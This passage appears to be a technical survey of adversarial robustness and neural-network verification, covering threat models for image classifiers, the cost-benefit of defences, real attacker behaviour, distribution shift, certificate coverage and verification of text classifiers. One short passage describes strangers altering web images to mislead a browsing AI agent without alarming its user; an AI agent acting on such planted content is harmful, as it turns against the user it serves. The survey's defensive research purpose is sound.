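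Many papers justify the limit by assuming that attackers need to be stealthy, with the norm as a rough measure of what people notice. Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, gives a different reason. His *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) calls norm balls a toy game for basic research, "not a current, applied security problem". Paying people to label every attacked image is slow and expensive, so researchers copy the label of a known image to everything near it. On this view, ε should be as large as possible without changing the class, whether or not people can see the change. Goodfellow and his colleagues had hoped that solving the game would help with other problems, but according to Gilmer and colleagues, the best solutions simply optimize for the ball and do not seem to carry over to other threat models.

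### Five kinds of freedom

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what they are free to submit, and look for a real system that faces each kind.

| Kind of input | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | a given input, altered so that nobody can tell it from the original | none found |
| Content-preserving change | a given input, altered in any way that keeps its content | illegally streaming a boxing match past a copyright filter |
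| Non-suspicious input | anything that seems ordinary to a person | a banned person in disguise, walking past cameras and guards |
| Content-constrained input | anything that carries a required payload | email spam |
| Unconstrained input | anything at all | unlocking a stolen phone that recognizes its owner's face |

The norm ball is closest to the first row, though it leaves out hard-to-see changes such as a one-pixel shift.

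In the boxing example, the attacker starts from a given input, as the norm ball assumes, but the size of the change doesn't matter. The viewers want the attacker to succeed and will put up with cropping, a wide border or a re-filmed television screen. Someone who posts compromising pictures of another person has similar freedom, because that person only has to be recognizable.

Non-suspicious inputs are harder to define. Suppose an attacker wants a voice assistant to unlock a door while its owner is in the room. The attacker could play a recording altered so slightly that it sounds normal, or a short burst of unintelligible noise. Gilmer and colleagues point out that which would arouse less suspicion depends on the deployment environment. The attack also works only if the assistant doesn't confirm the command aloud.

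Many attackers would benefit from a less noticeable change, because it gives them deniability or lets the attack work for longer. But an attacker who can't find an undetectable change can make a visible one instead, or start from a different input.

Gilmer and colleagues also tested content-preserving changes against a norm-ball defence by Madry and colleagues, which resists l-infinity changes of up to 0.3 on MNIST and which nobody had broken within that limit. Their attack altered only the background, defined as the pixels more than two steps from any pixel brighter than 0.7. The digits remained readable, but the defence had 0% robustness to the attack. A cruder attack, which drew a line at a random angle across the image, used no knowledge of the network and needed a median of six tries to cause an error.

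A ball large enough to contain the altered images would also have contained images of other digits. A network that fails inside the ball also fails against attackers with more freedom, but this experiment shows that a network can fail against those attackers without failing inside the ball.

### Stop signs, malware, spam and faces

An attacker who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign does not need to alter it subtly, though this is the most common example used to motivate norm-ball robustness. The attacker can cover the sign with a picture of another sign, put a bag over it or knock it down. Knocking it down takes no knowledge of machine learning and defeats every classifier in any light and from any angle. A subtle alteration takes expertise and may not work on the system in the car. It might stay in place longer, since a road crew will put a fallen sign back up, which would help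 the attacker but isn't necessary.

Road signs blow over in the wind, some junctions lack a sign they should have, and people wear shirts with road signs printed on them. A self-driving car has to cope with all of this whether or not anyone is attacking it. Gilmer and colleagues therefore doubt that a classifier is better if it resists tiny changes to an image but misreads ordinary signs more often. The car has to behave safely at the junction, and the classifier's answer on one image is only part of that.

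Neither the random starting point nor the norm fits malware. Two of the defence papers represent a program as a list of features and limit how many of them the attacker may change. But malware authors write their own programs instead of starting from a random one in the training data, and they can submit anything that compiles and does the intended harm. Some already encrypt the harmful part and vary the routine that decrypts it, so that each copy looks different but does the same thing. A limit on changed features would make sense only if those features were hard to change.

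Spammers sometimes put their advertisement in an image to get past text filters. They make the whole image from scratch, so there is no original for a norm ball to surround, and the only constraint is that the recipient can read the advertisement. The defender in the norm-ball game builds one network that must withstand every later attack, whereas a spam filter's owner can respond to new spam as it arrives. Gilmer and colleagues praise earlier work by Sculley, Wachman and Brodley, who noticed that spammers were deliberately misspelling telltale words and designed a filter to resist this. The filter still made errors in the worst case, but they designed it to withstand changes that real spammers were making.

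An attacker might try to fool face recognition in two settings. In the first, cameras look for people who are banned from an area, while guards watch for anything odd. A banned person can wear any disguise that looks like a real, mostly uncovered face. The cameras never see the undisguised face that day, so it doesn't matter how closely the disguise resembles it. In the second, the attacker has to pass a checkpoint as one particular authorized person. Researchers had shown that special glasses can fool the software, but a guard can compare the visitor with the photograph that the software matched. A good prosthetic mask fools both the guard and the software, so the attacker would prefer it. Neither attacker has a reason to make only a small change, and if nobody is watching, they don't need to look ordinary.

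Attackers have easier options in two other attack scenarios from the literature. A driver who wants to avoid camera fines can buy a clear spray meant to overexpose photographs of the number plate. If someone alters a cheque so that a machine reads a larger amount, the payment will probably be reversed once a bank teller looks at it, and ordinary forgery may work better.

### Attacks that change nothing

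The simplest attack, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, is to submit an unaltered input and hope that the network gets it wrong. Users of Not Hotdog, a phone app that decides whether a photograph shows a hot dog, did something like this for fun. Presumably without any expertise, they fooled the app with pictures of things such as a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot dog costume. Goodfellow adds that an attacker who has found one such input can submit it repeatedly.

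Norm-ball robustness gives no protection against an attacker who is free to choose the image, and training for it can make a network easier to fool. The 2026 verification competition included two certifiably trained CIFAR-10 networks. The one trained for radius 8/255 misclassifies about 43% of the unaltered test images, and the one trained for 2/255 misclassifies about 16%. Such an attacker will therefore find the first network easier to fool, although its certificates cover larger changes.

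Gilmer and colleagues conclude that if a defence increases ordinary errors, we should assume it makes the system less secure. Goodfellow disagrees, and their paper prints his view separately. He thinks accepting more ordinary errors for the sake of a defence can be worthwhile, depending on how often the system is attacked.

### When a defence pays for itself

Let p be the share of inputs that come from attackers. An undefended network has accuracy a₀ on ordinary inputs and r₀ on attacked ones, and a defended network has a₁ and r₁. The overall accuracy of either network is (1 − p)a + pr, so the defended one is better when

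(1 − p)a₁ + p r₁ > (1 − p)a₀ + p r₀.

Write C = a₀ − a₁ for the ordinary accuracy that the defence costs and G = r₁ − r₀ for the accuracy it gains under attack. If both are positive, the condition becomes pG > (1 − p)C, or

p > C / (C + G).

A defence that costs 5 percentage points and gains 45 pays for itself once more than 10% of inputs are attacks.

Gilmer and colleagues report a threshold of 7.1% for one defence, based on a graph in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018). Kannan and colleagues trained networks to give similar scores to an image and its attacked version. They used ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and an attack that refined l-infinity changes of up to 16/255 over ten steps. In their main results, the defence raised accuracy under attack from 0.7% to 27.9%, a gain of 27.2 points, while ordinary accuracy dipped to 72%.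 If the graph used the same gain, a threshold of 7.1% implies that the defence lowered ordinary accuracy by about 2.1 points.

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, later attacked the published networks with up to 1,000 steps instead of ten, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. Even if the undefended network gets every attacked image wrong, the gain is only 0.6 points, and with the same 2.1-point loss the threshold rises from 7.1% to about 78%. Kannan and colleagues accepted the finding but replied that their figures came from different networks, which they had not released.

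Better defences followed. *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019) reports that a network trained only on attacked images kept 39.2% accuracy on ImageNet against a 2,000-step attack, while logit pairing added just 2.1 points to a weaker baseline. If an undefended network scores zero under the same attack, and the defence lowers accuracy on unattacked images by 3 points, the defence improves overall accuracy only when more than 7.1% of inputs are attacked.

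The two CIFAR-10 networks above allow a similar estimate for certified training. Moving from the network trained for 2/255 to the one trained for 8/255 lowers ordinary accuracy by 26.35 points. Suppose that an attacker using perturbations of up to 8/255 always fools the first network, and fools the second on every image without a certificate. The gain under attack is then the second network's certified accuracy, 35.49 points, and the threshold is about 43%. The true threshold would be higher if the first network withstood some attacks, and lower if the second withstood more than its certificates prove.

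Goodfellow states that the calculation assumes all errors do equal harm and attacks are equally frequent whichever network is in use, although a weaker network may attract more of them. The first assumption is easy to relax. If an error under attack does k times as much harm as an ordinary one, kG replaces G in the formula, and with k = 10 the threshold falls from 7.1% to about 0.8%. So a defence can be worth having against rare attacks if they do enough damage.

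Goodfellow also warns that measured accuracy under attack is usually an upper bound, because a better attack may lower it, as Engstrom and colleagues then showed. Certified accuracy is a lower bound, so it doesn't have this problem. But p still has to come from the deployment environment, and it covers only attackers who stay within the norm ball, which excludes spammers who draw their own images.

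### What attackers do to deployed systems

Most published attacks use gradients, which measure how each small change to the input affects the network's output. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) investigated whether criminals use them too. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of AI failures, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples.

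They then obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. Such detectors check whether a page looks like that of a well-known brand (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, 2023). In July 2022, the company's detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 phishing pages, which experts had to sort by hand. The vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found decades-old tricks. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), a critique of research on such attacks, lists them as blurring, cropping and misspelling.

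This is good evidence that attackers use simple tricks, but weaker evidence that they don't use sophisticated ones. The 9,000 pages were those on which the detector was uncertain, so they would not include a page that a gradient attack had made it confidently accept. Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they cannot prove such attacks are absent, and call for forensic methods that would recognize them.

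Attackers may also stay inside a norm ball or leave it whether or not they compute gradients. A certificate covers every input in the ball, including those an attacker finds by guessing. The phishing study is evidence against using the norm ball as a specification because cropping a logo or respelling a name can change many pixels by a large amount, and a page unlike all the training data is not close to any of it.

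Attackers also face more than one network. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers that mix machine learning with other techniques. The first layers block attacks that rely on volume, including those that send many slightly different inputs to see which get through. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The verdict isn't immediate and depends on several layers, so attackers get little feedback. A certificate for one network in the last layer would cover only a small part of the system they have to get past.

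Attacks also take people's time. In a 2021 contest, teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector they could not inspect, using as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Research papers usually measure an attacker's effort in queries, which leaves out the hours the winners spent. Of 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at the four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three estimated costs in money, and none counted people's work.

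Collections of "real-world" attacks call for some caution. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examines cases from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, along with well-known papers. Often the attackers were academics who meant no harm, or the attack would not have achieved what a real attacker wanted. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* identifies a pattern in the catalogue's cases in which the attacker first finds a way to send unlimited queries and see the answers. In a survey of practitioners, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) finds that security incidents involving machine learning happen, but less often than ordinary ones.

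More recent work mostly agrees. *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, by Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, studied phishing messages that employees of five companies reported over ten months, all of which had passed every security layer in place. To analyse them, the researchers had to build a tool that could overcome cloaking, which hides a page's real content from automated scanners. Robustness to small input changes does not help a classifier that never receives the real page. The sample leaves out messages that fooled their recipients completely, because nobody reported those.

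*Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* concerns image classifiers that companies offer as cloud services, where attackers can see only the answers. Researchers have reported attacks that succeed over 95% of the time with fewer than 1,000 queries, but the paper finds them less effective against the real services, partly because of common mistakes in how researchers test them. For network intrusion detection systems, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) gives practical reasons to expect few gradient attacks. Outsiders have no access to the model and cannot easily query it, and its input features depend on one another, so an attacker cannot change each one freely. The paper also says there is no concrete evidence of such an attack in the wild, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this, so it isn't independent confirmation.

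Some evidence points the other way. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) warns that attacks on machine-learning systems are much more frequent than many practitioners realize, though it also notes a gap between the threats researchers study and those practitioners face. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes researchers using gradients to attack a malware detector in commercial use. They concede that a real adversary might instead make random changes and keep whichever worked best. A product can evidently be vulnerable to gradient attacks even if criminals have so far preferred other methods. None of these studies measures how many inputs come from attackers who stay within a norm ball, so nobody can yet assign p a reliable value in the break-even formula.

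### Who could compare the two versions?

Gilmer and colleagues allowed that a real case of an indistinguishable change might be found later. Such a case needs someone who can compare the altered input with the original and would stop the attack if they noticed any difference.

Content matching, in which a platform compares uploads with known prohibited material, does not usually meet this condition. The uploader wants to preserve the content, as in the boxing example, but the audience will accept visible changes.

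Images aimed at AI agents come closer to the norm-ball threat model. An agent that browses the web for a user sees pictures posted by strangers, and a stranger who wants to mislead the agent without alarming the user has a good reason to hide the alteration. But the stranger also chooses the picture, and the user has never seen the original, so the altered version only has to look ordinary.

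## Ordinary variation and inputs outside every certified ball

A deployed network receives images that differ from those in its dataset even when nobody is attacking it. Fog comes down, a lens gets scratched, or the operator moves the camera or opens a site in another country. These changes are rarely small in any norm, so the changed version of a known image usually lies outside the ball certified around that image. Most of the images the network receives are new rather than altered versions of known ones, so certificates for known images do not apply to them.

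### Changes in light, weather and place

If dimmer light lowers every pixel value by a fifth, a pixel at 0.8 drops to 0.64, a change of about 41 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. The usual radius for small photographs is 8 steps. Cropping a picture slightly and enlarging it back to its original size also produces large pixel distances, because it shifts nearly every outline.

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a network learned from and the data it is later given. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) divides these shifts into synthetic ones, made by modifying existing images, and natural ones, which consist of unmodified images. The best-known synthetic test is ImageNet-C, a set of "common corruptions" of ImageNet photographs. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) counts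 19 types of corruption in four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital damage.

Natural shifts take more work to collect. ImageNet-R has 30,000 paintings, sketches, embroideries and other renditions of ImageNet objects. ObjectNet shows familiar objects against unusual backgrounds, rotated or from odd viewpoints. The survey *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025) puts the resulting loss of accuracy at 40 to 45 percentage points. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (Basart, 2021) describes a set of shop fronts from Google's street photographs, with separate tests for a different year, a new camera system and a different country.

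Any norm ball big enough to contain large, ordinary changes to a picture would also contain pictures of other things. But training a network to resist small changes might also make it better at coping with large ones, and people can test whether it does.

### Does norm-ball training help?

There is a good argument that robustness within a small ball also protects against random noise that lands far outside it. Suppose the boundary between two classes is flat near an image of 3,072 values and lies at an l2 distance of 0.5. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per value has a total length of about 5.5, so the noisy image is far outside the ball of radius 0.5. But the noise has a random direction, and its component toward the boundary has a standard deviation of only 0.1. The noisy image crosses the boundary only if that component exceeds five standard deviations, which happens about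 three times in ten million. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) makes the general point that moving the boundary further from an image provably increases robustness to random noise.

The argument depends on the noise being random. A change in contrast shifts all the pixels in a coordinated way, and most of that shift could be toward the decision boundary. In Basart's results on ImageNet-C, an adversarially trained network (one trained on attacked images) did worse on images with altered contrast than AlexNet, a network from 2012.

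Taori and colleagues ran the broadest test of natural shifts at the time. They evaluated 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions. These included 78 ordinary networks, 86 with some technique meant to improve robustness, and 30 trained on far more data. More accurate networks usually do better on shifted images too, so they needed a measure that allows for this. Let acc₁ be a network's accuracy on the standard test images and acc₂ its accuracy on the shifted ones. They fitted a curve β to the ordinary networks that predicts acc₂ from acc₁, and defined

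effective robustness = acc₂ − β(acc₁).

They also defined relative robustness, which is acc₂ minus the acc₂ of the same network trained without the technique. Effective and relative robustness can have opposite signs. Suppose an ordinary network scores 76% on standard images and 60% on shifted ones, and training for robustness changes these scores to 65% and 55%. If ordinary networks with 65% accuracy on standard images typically get 50% on the shifted ones, the effective robustness is +5 points and the relative robustness is −5. The robustness-trained network does better on shifted images than its standard accuracy would suggest, but the ordinary network is still the better choice because it is more accurate on both sets.

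On video, norm-ball training often gave positive effective robustness but negative relative robustness. The tests required a network to classify the worst frame among near-identical neighbours, which is about as close as a natural shift gets to a norm ball. Adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one collection of videos and 4.9 on another, but the average relative robustness of those based on ResNet-50, a standard design, was −8.5 and −0.7 points.

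Even effective robustness was missing on ImageNetV2, a test set that other researchers built by repeating the original collection process. Taori and colleagues found a correlation of −0.05 between networks' resistance to norm-bounded attacks and their effective robustness on the new photographs. For resistance to common corruptions, the correlation was 0.24. Only training on much more data helped across several natural shifts, and the gains were small.

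The clearest success was on ImageNet-R, where one network that combined adversarial training with a design change had an effective robustness of 22.7 points. Its relative robustness was 5.7, which means it outperformed its ordinary counterpart on those images. This is probably because sketches and embroideries keep an object's shape but lose its texture, and adversarial training discourages a network from relying on fine texture. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) reports another success, with sound.

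Later image results are also mixed. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) cites work in which adversarial training reduced robustness on some shifted datasets. In *Generalist++* (2025), two adversarially trained networks kept about 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with the most severe common corruptions, but only 41% to 42% on CIFAR-100. Mixing in ordinary training raised the larger network's CIFAR-100 score to 46.35%. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that classifiers trained on learned models of difficult natural conditions scored up to 20 to 30 points higher in those conditions than adversarially robust classifiers.

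The newest comparison, *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tested ordinary and adversarially trained networks without any distribution shift, on the same 50,000 unmodified ImageNet photographs. With ResNet-50 and an l2 training radius of 1, both networks were right on 66.1% of the photographs, only the ordinary one on 10.0%, and only the adversarially trained one on 4.3%. At radius 3 the last two figures were 16.9% and 3.6%, so training at the larger radius lost more of the images the ordinary network got right and gained fewer of those it got wrong.

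Zhang and colleagues think fine detail misleads the ordinary network on the photographs that only the robust one gets right. When they filtered out such detail, the ordinary network classified 31.8% of these photographs correctly. That is suggestive, but almost any alteration will fix some images in a set that the network got wrong. When they cropped 2% from the edges, about a third of the photographs were no longer ones that only the robust network got right, but a similar number of others took their place. Even a trivial change in framing can therefore change which images a network gets wrong.

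### Coverage and the data manifold

The coverage of a set of certificates can be written as a probability. If x is an input drawn at random from those the network will meet, and B₁, …, Bₙ are the certified balls, then

coverage = probability that x lies in at least one of B₁, …, Bₙ.

A certified accuracy of 35% means that 35% of the test images are centres of certified balls with the right label. We can't infer from this what share of new images will land in one of those balls.

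Certified accuracy estimates how often a verifier would succeed on new images if someone ran it on each one as it arrived. Every input would then have a ball around it, but running the verifier takes time, and without a label for the new image, nobody knows whether the certified answer is right.

Calculating coverage requires knowing which inputs the network will receive. Researchers call this set the data manifold. It is a tiny part of the input space, since nearly every possible arrangement of pixels is noise that no camera will produce. Cordeiro and colleagues define it as the distribution of inputs that a network receives during operation, so how often each input occurs matters too.

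For most tasks, the data manifold has no formula. Someone who could write down exactly which arrangements of pixels show a handwritten 7 would already have a program for recognizing 7s and would not need a neural network. The manifold also depends on place and time. Cameras on roads in Norway and Dubai record different images, and a new model of truck adds images that older datasets could not have included.

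An l-infinity ball of radius 0.05 spans at most a tenth of the range in each coordinate, so for MNIST's 784 pixels its volume is at most 10⁻⁷⁸⁴ of the whole space. Balls around all 60,000 training images together fill at most 6 × 10⁻⁷⁸⁰ of it. Real digits might still cluster so tightly that the balls contain most of them, so this calculation alone doesn't show that most digits fall outside.

### Test digits that no ball reaches

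Geng, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, checked whether test images fall inside the certified balls around training images. In one example, a test image of the digit 1 is at an l-infinity distance of 0.5294 from its nearest training image. That training image has an adversarial example at a distance of 0.2, so its certified ball must have a radius below 0.2 and cannot contain the test image. The largest radius in the 2021 verification competition was 0.05.

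They also measured the distances between all pairs of MNIST images with the same label. In every class, even the closest pair was well over 0.05 apart. They report that balls around the training images cover 0% of the test images.

MNIST is an unfavourable case for the l-infinity norm, because displacing one pen stroke gives a distance close to 1. But a better network would not make the approach work, since 0.5294 is above 0.5, the radius at which no network can be robust around images of two different digits.

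### Specifying inputs by the network's own activity

Geng and colleagues propose describing the inputs for a given digit by the activity of the network's hidden units instead of by their pixels. Two images of a 1 can be far apart in pixels and still switch on many of the same hidden units.

1. Run every training image of that digit through the network and record which ReLU units are active, meaning that the number entering them is positive.
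2. Choose a threshold δ, say 0.99. Put each unit that is active for at least 99% of the images on an "on" list and each unit that is active for at most 1% on an "off" list. Ignore the other units.
3. The two lists form a neural activation pattern. An input follows the pattern if every unit on the first list is active and every unit on the second is inactive.
4. Ask a verifier to prove that the network gives the chosen digit for every input that follows the pattern.

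The small network from the first section shows why the last step is necessary. Its margin for A over B is ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + 2 × ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5) − 0.5. If both units are off, the margin is −0.5, so the answer is B. This proves the answer for every non-negative input with x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.5, a triangle that no single box could match. The pattern "both on" does not guarantee the answer A. Both units are on at the example input (0.6, 0.4), where the answer is A, but they are also on at (0.3, 0.25), where the margin is −0.35 and the answer is B.

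Patterns also make verification easier. When a pattern fixes a ReLU unit as on or off, the unit behaves linearly, so the verifier doesn't have to split it into two cases.

A lower δ puts more units on the lists, which makes the pattern harder to follow. The totals below sum the MNIST results for all ten digits.

| δ | Test images (of 10,000) that follow their own digit's pattern | Matches with another digit's pattern |
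|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9,749 | 208 |
| 0.99 | 7,815 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 2,924 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 778 | 0 |

At δ = 0.99, Geng and colleagues proved that no input can follow the patterns of two digits at once. For the digit 1, they also proved that the network classifies every image that follows the pattern as a 1, however far the image is from the training data. The pattern covers 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1, or 84%. This is a big improvement on 0%, but it is for only one digit, whose images resemble one another more than those of any other digit do. The totals in the table include patterns for which they report no such proof.

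They also combined patterns with norm balls, so that the network had to classify correctly only those inputs in the ball that followed the pattern. They took seven MNIST problems with known counterexamples from the 2021 competition. With δ = 0.99, the verifier proved the combined property for six of them at radius 0.3. On CIFAR-10, with δ = 0.9 and radius 0.12, it succeeded on three of seven problems, but each proof ruled out only one wrong class.

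Those balls still contain the counterexamples. The combined specification excludes them because they do not follow the pattern, but an attacker can still submit them. To benefit from the proof, a deployed system would have to check every input against the pattern and treat those that fail as unverified. For the digit 1, 16% of ordinary test images would fail.

A deeper weakness is that the specification comes from the network it is meant to test. If a network has learned to recognize 8s by the number of bright pixels, its pattern for 8 will probably reflect this, and the proof will still succeed. The claim that inputs following a pattern show the matching digit rests on statistical evidence from the same dataset. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the combined region contains "garbage" images as well as good ones.

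Later work made the patterns less restrictive. In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) removed units from a pattern one at a time, keeping each removal if the verifier could still complete the proof. One test used a region of the input space of ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance network, where the right advice is a weak left turn. Certified boxes around three points covered 4.23% of this region. A pattern learned from the whole region covered 26.36%, and removing unnecessary units raised this to 32.43%. Three boxes are a weak baseline, since the input has so few dimensions that one could add more. Adding boxes does not work for images. For VGG-19, a large image network, they could estimate minimal patterns, but verifying them was still impractical.

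### Properties of the whole input space

Another way to close the coverage gap is to prove something about all inputs, so that nobody has to say which ones the network will meet. Since no useful classifier satisfies global robustness in its plain form, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, require it only where the network is confident. They measure confidence by the gap between the highest score and the next highest. For a class c, a confidence level δ (unrelated to the threshold above) and a set of permitted changes, the property is:

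for all inputs x and all permitted changes, if the network answers c at x with confidence at least δ, it also answers c at the changed input.

Their verifier, VHAGaR, searches for the smallest δ at which this holds. In the two-unit network, changing each input by up to 0.1 can lower the margin by at most 0.4. So the network's answer stays A wherever the margin is above 0.4, but it can change at some inputs with smaller margins. For example, (0.55, 0.24) has a margin of 0.39, and lowering both coordinates by 0.1 reduces the margin to −0.01.

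Once somebody has computed this number, checking a new input against it takes almost no extra computation. The network produces its scores, and if the gap between them is large enough, the guarantee applies, however far the input is from the training data. Coverage is then the share of inputs in use whose gap is large enough, which an operator can measure by counting. The guarantee still covers only the permitted changes. If these form a small l-infinity ball, it doesn't cover fog, although VHAGaR can also handle six other kinds of change, including brightness and shifts.

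Finding δ takes a lot of computation. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen used small networks for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10, and allowed three hours per problem. In one case they asked how confident an MNIST network must be that a digit is a 2 for a black square of 3 by 3 pixels at the centre to be unable to change its answer to a 3. VHAGaR found the exact value. Often it returned only a lower and an upper bound on δ, which were 1.9 apart on average, compared with 154.7 for Marabou, an established general verifier. A network with ten classes needs a separate search for each class and each kind of change.

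"All inputs" includes meaningless ones. If the network confidently classifies some pattern of static as a 2, and a small change can overturn that classification, δ has to exceed the network's confidence in it, and genuine 2s classified with confidence below δ lose their guarantee. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen would prefer to restrict the property to meaningful images, but that requires a formal description of those images, which generally doesn't exist. The lack of a formula for the data manifold therefore affects this guarantee too, but by making it too cautious rather than too narrow.

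Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, discuss a version that gives the network an extra answer, "not robust here". Two nearby inputs must receive the same class unless the network gives the extra answer to at least one of them. This permits erratic behaviour on static, provided the network flags it. But a network that gives the extra answer to every input also satisfies the property, so one still has to check how often the network gives it on real images.

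Boetius and Leue also show how to check global properties with existing verifiers. These properties compare two or more runs of a network, so the method joins several copies of the network into a larger one. A small network at the front generates the copies' inputs, and another at the end checks their outputs. This makes the proof bigger, because two copies have twice as many undecided ReLU units, which can square the number of cases.

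Another of their examples is monotonicity, which requires that an output never rise (or never fall) as one particular input increases. For instance, a braking controller should never brake less because an obstacle is closer. The property needs no example inputs or radius, and applying it to unrealistic inputs usually does little harm.

Monotonicity is also easy to specify incorrectly, because the other inputs must stay fixed while the chosen one increases. The formula that Boetius and Leue print lets them vary freely. Taken literally, it requires the output to depend on the chosen input alone, so a verifier would reject a controller that also used the car's speed. Even a correct version works only when individual inputs have a meaning. Engineers know which way distance should affect braking, but nobody can say whether brightening one pixel should make a picture more like a cat.

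## Text and language models

A norm measures the difference between two lists of numbers, and a sentence isn't a list of numbers. A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. Each token has an identifying number, but the numbers are only labels, so "good" and "hammer" could be tokens 500 and 501 without being close in meaning.

Anyone who wants to certify a text classifier therefore has to define a distance between texts first. One option is to count the changes that turn one text into another. A second is to convert the texts into vectors and draw norm balls around those.

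### Counting edits

Inserting one word into the review "The film was good" gives "The film was not good", which reverses the verdict. The paraphrase "I enjoyed watching it" keeps the verdict but is four word replacements away. If a classifier labels the review correctly and is certified to give the same label to every text within one word edit of it, the classifier mislabels the negated version, and its certificate doesn't cover the paraphrase.

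Pixel distance has the same two faults, but with images one can at least shrink the ball. Text edits come in whole numbers, so the smallest useful radius is one edit. Even if edits are counted in characters instead of words, one edit can change the meaning of a sentence, as when replacing a single letter turns "The film was not good" into "The film was now good".

Whether an edit matters also depends on the task. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, worked with one classifier that recognizes questions about whether a chatbot is human and another that recognizes medical queries. Adding "not" to "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?" leaves it a question about identity, so they allowed that change for the first classifier. They ruled it out for the second, where "pain when straightening knee" would have become "no pain when straightening knee".

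### Balls in the embedding space

An embedding is a function, usually a trained network, that turns a word or a sentence into a vector. Ideally, texts with similar meanings get nearby vectors. A verifier can then treat a norm ball around a sentence's vector just like a norm ball around an image.

Most vectors in an embedding space do not correspond to any sentence, whereas every point in pixel space is a picture. A proof about a ball may therefore cover no real text except the one at its centre, and a counterexample may be a vector that no text can produce. Casadio and colleagues call this problem the "embedding gap".

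The embedding can also place sentences with different meanings close together. "Good" and "bad" appear in similar contexts, so embeddings learned from context often put them near each other. Casadio and colleagues used Vicuna, an open chatbot, to rephrase sentences. Given "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?", it produced a question about whether someone enjoys conversation, which no longer asks whether the listener is human. If the vector of that question lies inside a region verified for identity questions, the classifier is guaranteed to misclassify it.

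Their identity classifier has a practical purpose, since proposed laws would require chatbots to disclose that they are not human. An embedding model with 22 million parameters encodes each sentence, and a small classifier takes 30 numbers per sentence as input. Its stated dimensions imply about 4,200 parameters. The verifier checks only the small classifier, so the proof does not cover mistakes by the embedding model.

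Casadio and colleagues compared several kinds of region. The simplest is an l-infinity ball, or cube, around each sentence's vector. They also used the smallest box that contains the vectors of a sentence's variants, as in the safeNLP competition benchmark, and rotated its axes for a tighter fit. For the identity questions, they made variants by deleting, repeating or reordering words or changing the tense. For the medical queries, they used a program that rewrites whole sentences. As an extreme case, they drew one box around all the sentences of a class and trimmed it to exclude known sentences of the other class.

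To measure how much real language the regions contain, they generated another 144,500 variants of the identity questions and 11,209 variants of the medical queries, then counted how many fell inside any region.

| Region | Identity questions: regions proved | Identity questions: variants inside | Medical queries: regions proved | Medical queries: variants inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube of radius 0.005 | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
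| Cube of radius 0.05 | 0.00% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Box around a sentence's variants | 1.80% | 47.67% | 50.09% | 28.74% |
| One box around the whole class | 0.00% | 50.91% | 0.00% | 37.13% |

The 989 small cubes around medical queries in the first row contain only ten of the 11,209 variants. A paper that gave only the share of regions proved would make this result look much better than it is.

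The boxes built from variants are a better compromise, mostly because they are easier to verify. For medical queries, they contain hardly more variants than the larger cubes, although their average volume is about 200 times that of the cubes. The proofs in the table come from ERAN, an incomplete verifier. Marabou, a complete verifier, raised the share of these boxes proved to 11.69% for identity questions and 61.57% for medical queries. Training the classifiers on such boxes raised it further, to 45.12% and 82.24%.

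The shares of variants that fall inside the regions overstate coverage. They count every region, including those where the proof failed, so they don't show how many variants fell in a *verified* region. The variants are also machine-made alterations of the same sentences the regions were drawn around, and some of the alterations are of the same types used to draw them. A question that a new user phrases in their own words may fall much further away.

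### Certificates for edits and substitutions

Other methods define the perturbation set by changes to the text itself. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) measures the distance between two texts as the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one into the other. The property is otherwise the same as norm-ball robustness, with a whole number of edits as the radius.

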